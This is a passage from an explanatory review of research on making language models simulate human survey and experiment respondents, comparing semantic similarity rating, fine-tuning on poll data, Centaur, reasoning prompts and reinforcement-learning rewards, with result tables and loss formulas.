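Suppose the similarities for ratings 1 to 5 are 0.50, 0.52, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.58. Subtracting 0.50 and rescaling gives 0%, 8%, 20%, 40% and 32%. Without the subtraction, every rating would get between 18% and 22%. The researchers average the result over six sets of reference statements, then over all the simulated customers.

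Because each reply produces a distribution, the results would look varied even if every simulated customer wrote the same sentence. The method can therefore correct the totals without making the simulated customers differ more from one another.

### What 90% of human reliability means

Maier and colleagues tested the method on 57 surveys about ideas for personal care products, with 9,300 US participants in total. They compared it with a direct rating and with a follow-up rating, in which the same model reads the written reply in a new conversation and converts it to a number.

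The score for how well the distributions matched is 1 minus the largest gap between the cumulative shares of the model's answers and people's answers. A model that gave 45%, 35% and 20% where people gave 60%, 30% and 10% would score 0.85. The table also shows how well each method ranked the products, as a percentage of human reliability.

| Answer format | GPT-4o: distribution | GPT-4o: ranking | Gemini 2.0 Flash: distribution | Gemini 2.0 Flash: ranking |
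|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | 0.26 | 80% | 0.39 | 80% |
| Follow-up rating | 0.72 | 85% | 0.59 | 90% |
| Semantic similarity | 0.88 | 90% | 0.80 | about 90% |

The direct ratings matched so poorly because the models nearly always answered 3, while most people answered 4 or 5.

The often-quoted 90% doesn't mean that the model was right about 90% of people. The researchers correlated the products' average ratings from simulated customers with those from a random half of the human participants. They then divided by the correlation between the two human halves, averaging both correlations over 2,000 random splits:

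$$\rho = \frac{E[R_{\text{human, simulated}}]}{E[R_{\text{human, human}}]}$$

Most products had an average rating close to 4.0, so chance differences in who took part could easily change their order. As in other split-half comparisons, a prediction without sampling noise could score above 100%. The 90% means the simulation ranked the products nearly as well as a second group of people half the size of the original survey. That would help a company choose which ideas to test further.

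The follow-up rating resembles a short chain of thought, since the model writes a reaction before that reaction is rated. GPT-4o's match with the human distribution rose from 0.26 to 0.72, but the follow-up prompt also included example statements with the ratings they deserve. The researchers needed those examples to avoid narrow distributions, so much of the improvement probably came from explaining the scale.

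Matching the distribution of people's ratings was also rather easy. Removing all demographic details from Gemini's prompt raised the match to 0.91, because the model then rated nearly everything 4 or 5, as people do. But its ranking of the products fell from 92% of human reliability to 50%. An ordinary machine-learning model trained on people's answers to half of the surveys reached 65% on ranking, still below semantic similarity rating.

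The researchers tuned the reference statements by hand on the same 57 surveys, so they don't know how well those statements would work elsewhere. When they wrote new statements for one other question, about how relevant the product idea was, the method ranked the products less well than the follow-up rating did (82% against 91%), although its distributions were closer to the human ones. The simulated customers' answers varied with age and income roughly as people's do, but less reliably with gender, region and ethnicity, and they rated unattractive products too harshly. The human benchmark measures only stated intent, and many people who say they would buy a product never do. The researchers work for Colgate-Palmolive and the consulting firm PyMC Labs, both of which could benefit from a cheap replacement for consumer surveys.

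The probabilities from the 14 decision models that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested have a similar limitation. These probabilities improved the totals, but all 14 sets predicted each employee's own answers worse than the other employees' answer frequencies did.

### Training a model on survey results

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller and more specialized set of examples. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, fine-tuned base models on the results of opinion surveys. The prompt names a group and asks a question, and training adjusts the model's probabilities $q_i$ for the option letters towards the group's real shares $p_i$. The loss, averaged over questions and groups, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

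$$L = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i} = \sum_i p_i \log p_i - \sum_i p_i \log q_i$$

The first sum on the right doesn't depend on the model, and the rest is the ordinary pretraining loss. If $z_i$ is the model's raw score for option $i$, before it converts the scores to probabilities, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = q_i - p_i$$

Suppose 60% of a group chooses A over B and the model gives A a probability of 92%. Training lowers A's score and raises B's until the model also gives A 60%. A reward for matching a randomly chosen respondent would instead keep raising A's score.

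Suh and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 22 demographic groups' answers to 3,229 Pew questions. They tested the models on Pew questions about other topics and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. The table shows the Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and people's answers, first with the best prompt the researchers tried and then after fine-tuning.

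| Predictor | New Pew questions | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 → 0.106 | 0.206 → 0.121 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 → 0.096 | 0.175 → 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 → 0.094 | 0.160 → 0.096 |
| Resampled human respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Fine-tuning reduced the distance between the models' answers and people's answers by roughly a third to two-fifths. After fine-tuning, Mistral 7B was closer to people than a model ten times its size that had not been fine-tuned. The best result was still about three times as far from people's answers as a new sample of respondents would be.

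The gains extended to groups that weren't in the training data. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B closed 47% of the gap between the model without fine-tuning and the resampled humans for groups in the training data, and 45% for age groups, none of which were. The fine-tuned model also gave similar answers for people with similar levels of education, as in a real survey, even though its training included only two of the six levels. This shows that it had learned to use the description of the group and not just to predict the national average.

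More training data would help, but slowly. A quarter of the training set produced 72–78% of the improvement from the full set. Suh and colleagues extend the trend and estimate that Mistral would need 25 times as much data to reach a distance of 0.07, but this estimate is very uncertain because it extends so far beyond the data.

### Centaur and ordinary instruction tuning

Centaur shows what happens when the training data comes from psychology laboratories instead of polls. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of over 10 million choices by 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The transcripts mark each human choice with special brackets. As Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) explain in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, only the text inside the brackets counts towards the loss:

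$$L = -\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{human choices}} \log P(x_t \mid \text{everything before } x_t)$$

The model therefore learns to predict what people chose, and not the wording of the instructions.

On SimBench, Centaur scored 8.54, compared with 16.56 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same base model. Hu and colleagues found that both did better than the base model. Centaur kept the base model's spread of answers on questions that divide people, while instruction tuning helped most on questions where people agree.

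Centaur's score on SimBench suggests that training on millions of laboratory choices doesn't make a model good at simulating people in every setting. The eight-point difference doesn't show that training on human choices is worse in general, because most of SimBench is unlike the experiments that Centaur learned from. If the researchers read Centaur's answers from token probabilities, as they did for base models, the answer format also put it at a disadvantage.

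### Reasoning and fine-tuning on the same experiments

Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, compared a reasoning prompt with fine-tuning on the same measure. They collected 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments, trained models on 170 of the experiments and tested on the other 40. The models answered as individual people with specified demographics. The table shows the Wasserstein distance on a scale from 0 to 1.

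| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.219 | 0.205 |
| Prompt for reasoning | 0.174 | 0.166 |
| Fine-tuned on answers | 0.153 | 0.151 |
| Fine-tuned on answers with synthetic reasons | 0.165 | 0.164 |

Equal shares scored 0.203, and resampled human answers scored 0.125.

The reasoning prompt achieved about 70% of the improvement that fine-tuning did, without any human data. This is unusually good evidence for reasoning, since similar prompts made the match worse in the noodle study by Moon and colleagues. The two small models may have had more room to improve, because their direct answers were no closer to people's than giving every option an equal share. The larger GPT-4o started at 0.174 and improved only to 0.169. Varied chains of thought may also have spread out answers that were too similar, but the researchers didn't test this.

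Fine-tuning on answers slightly lowered Qwen's score for predicting individuals, from 72.9 to 69.5 out of 100. This is the known trade-off between predicting individuals accurately and producing realistic variation.

Training on reasons as well as answers did not help with new experiments. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reasons after seeing each person's answer, so it could always make them fit. The fine-tuned model learned to write similar reasons, but it had to do so before it had an answer to justify. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) uses the same approach with GPT-5.4, which writes 60 to 120 words of first-person reasoning towards an answer the researchers have already specified.

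Synthetic reasons did help when the model had already trained on other parts of the same experiment. For experimental conditions held out of the training data, Llama's distance fell from 0.219 to 0.077 after training on answers alone and to 0.063 when reasons were added. For new outcome questions, it fell from 0.224 to 0.125 with answers alone and to 0.114 with reasons. A researcher who has run most of an experiment and wants to predict another condition might therefore benefit from adding reasons, while one planning a new study probably wouldn't.

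### Rewarding predictions of people's choices

Reinforcement learning doesn't require anyone to supply the reasons behind people's answers. The model writes several chains of thought for the same question, and training raises the probability of those that lead to better predictions of people's answers.

The cleanest comparison with direct answers comes from Zhu and colleagues, who used the Choices13k gambles. They trained copies of Qwen2.5 7B on the same 13,102 problems, either to state the shares of people choosing each gamble immediately or to reason first. If $p_B$ is the real share choosing gamble B and $o_B$ is the model's estimate, the main reward for the reasoning model was

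$$R = 1 - |o_B - p_B|$$

If 71% of people chose B and the model predicted 60%, the reward was 0.89. Because the model predicts a distribution, the reward is highest when its prediction matches the true split, so this training does not push the model toward the majority answer.

On 1,462 new problems, the mean squared error was 0.0148 with reasoning and 0.0144 with direct answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Training the model in Centaur's style gave 0.0155. All three correspond to a typical error of about 12 percentage points. In Liu and colleagues' tests on problems from the same collection, GPT-4-Turbo's stated shares had a mean squared error of 0.120 even when it wrote out its reasoning. The models and the exact problems differ, but training on human choices seems to have helped far more than asking for reasoning.

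Reasoning training did significantly worse than direct training with a weaker model, Gemma 2 2B, which never learned to calculate the gambles' expected values in its chains of thought. Reasoning also takes more compute, since each prediction used 500 to 650 tokens instead of at most 30.

Reasoning added an explanation of why people might choose as they do. Qwen's chains of thought were mostly about expected value and risk aversion. When the researchers replaced the human data with the choices of a perfect expected-value maximizer, the chains shifted towards calculating and comparing expected values. This suggests that reasoning doesn't have to make simulated people too rational if training rewards accurate predictions of real people's choices.

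### Rewarding a match with one person

*Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate model to reproduce the political opinions of each of 18 Swiss candidates, six German parties and 21 American voters. Each model first learned from example arguments, then wrote its own reasoning and received a reward when its answer matched the person's or party's. The researchers tested the models on questions held out of training.

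They scored the models by macro-F1, which combines the share of predicted answers that are right with the share of real answers that are correctly predicted, and gives rare answers the same weight as common ones. Adding the reward improved the score in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, and by 3.3 points on average across all nine. The best score was 70.7 for the Swiss candidates (random answers would get 50) but only 45.4 for the American voters (random answers would get 33).

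The comparison shows that rewarding correct predictions works better than imitating arguments alone. It doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models trained without the reward had also learned to write arguments before answering. Each Swiss candidate and American voter had only 12 test questions. The study measures individual answers, so it can't show whether a simulated population would have the right spread of answers.

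The models had particular trouble with neutral answers and were less accurate for people on the right. To test whether political bias in the model explained the lower accuracy for the right, the researchers reversed every answer given by the Swiss candidates and retrained. Candidates on the right became easier to predict and those on the left harder, but accuracy for the right was still below the left's original level. So bias in the model probably isn't the whole explanation, and some sets of opinions may be inherently harder to predict.

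### Accuracy, spread and differences between groups

In *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 4B on Pew surveys and measured all three properties. They trained one version to predict the distribution of answers directly, using essentially the same loss as Suh and colleagues. They trained another to reason first and rewarded it for matching the individual respondent. For a third, they added a reward for bringing its answers closer to the distribution within the respondent's demographic groups.

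The table first gives results for familiar questions answered by new people, then for new questions. The group differences figure is the correlation between how far each group departs from the overall distribution in the simulation and how far it departs in the survey.

| Method | Individual accuracy | Jensen-Shannon divergence | Group differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled baseline | 46.4% / 51.3% | 0.007 / 0.006 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
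| Reasoning prompt, no training | 39.9% / 51.5% | 0.169 / 0.120 | 0.22 / 0.23 |
| Direct training on distributions | 47.2% / 45.9% | 0.008 / 0.031 | 0.08 / 0.06 |
| Reasoning, individual reward | 51.6% / 53.5% | 0.104 / 0.103 | 0.30 / 0.31 |
| Reasoning, both rewards | 52.4% / 53.1% | 0.068 / 0.088 | 0.33 / 0.33 |

Direct training matched the distributions far better than reasoning did, even on new questions. But on familiar questions it did no better than predicting the pooled distribution for every group, and it recovered little of the difference between groups. The reasoning models captured those differences much better and kept this advantage on new questions.

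This is the best evidence that reasoning trained on human answers can help a model use a persona, but the direct method was at a disadvantage. Its prompt listed up to 12 traits, while its target was the answer distribution of one of the person's groups, picked at random. Suppose 80% of Republicans support a policy, but support is 50% in each of a Republican's 12 other groups, including the whole sample. The model would learn an average of about 52% for that person, which nearly erases the effect of party. Suh and colleagues named only one group in each prompt and used that group's answers as the target, which probably explains why their directly trained models did learn group differences.

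Rewarding individual matches encourages a model to concentrate on the most likely answers, so the trade-off between accuracy and variation may also explain some of the reasoning models' higher accuracy.

The additional reward partly counteracts this concentration. For questions whose options have no order, a model that gives answer $a$ for someone in group $g$ earns

$$R = \mathbf{1}[a = a_{\text{person}}] + \left(p_g(a) - f_g(a)\right)$$

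plus a small reward for the correct format. Here $p_g(a)$ is the share of the group that chose $a$, and $f_g(a)$ is the share of the model's own recent answers. If 60% of a group chose A but the model has been choosing it 90% of the time, answering A costs 0.30 and answering B earns an extra 0.30.

The two rewards favor different answer distributions, so the result is a compromise. If nothing in the profiles separates the 60% who chose A from the 40% who chose B, the average reward is $0.6 + (0.6 - f)$ for A and $0.4 + (0.4 - (1 - f))$ for B, where $f$ is the model's share of A. These are equal when $f$ is 0.70, so the model would settle at 70/30 instead of 60/40 in this simplified version, which ignores the drift penalty and the way training rescales rewards. In the experiment, the extra reward reduced the divergence by 34.5% on familiar questions but only 14.6% on new ones.

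All three trained versions gave similar results when the researchers repeated the training with different random seeds. Still, the study covers one small model and one survey panel, and even its new questions came from that panel.

A different objective might avoid the compromise. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) trains a model's chain of thought to make the real human reply in a conversation more probable. Applied to a survey question $x$, with $c$ for a chain of thought and $a$ for an answer, the loss would be

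$$L = -\sum_a p(a) \log \sum_c P(c \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, c)$$

This is the same loss as in pretraining, but with the model's answers averaged over its chains of thought. If people split 60/40 on a question, the loss is lowest when the model's answers split 60/40 too. The model could therefore keep different chains for different people's reasons, and dropping the minority's chains would raise the loss.
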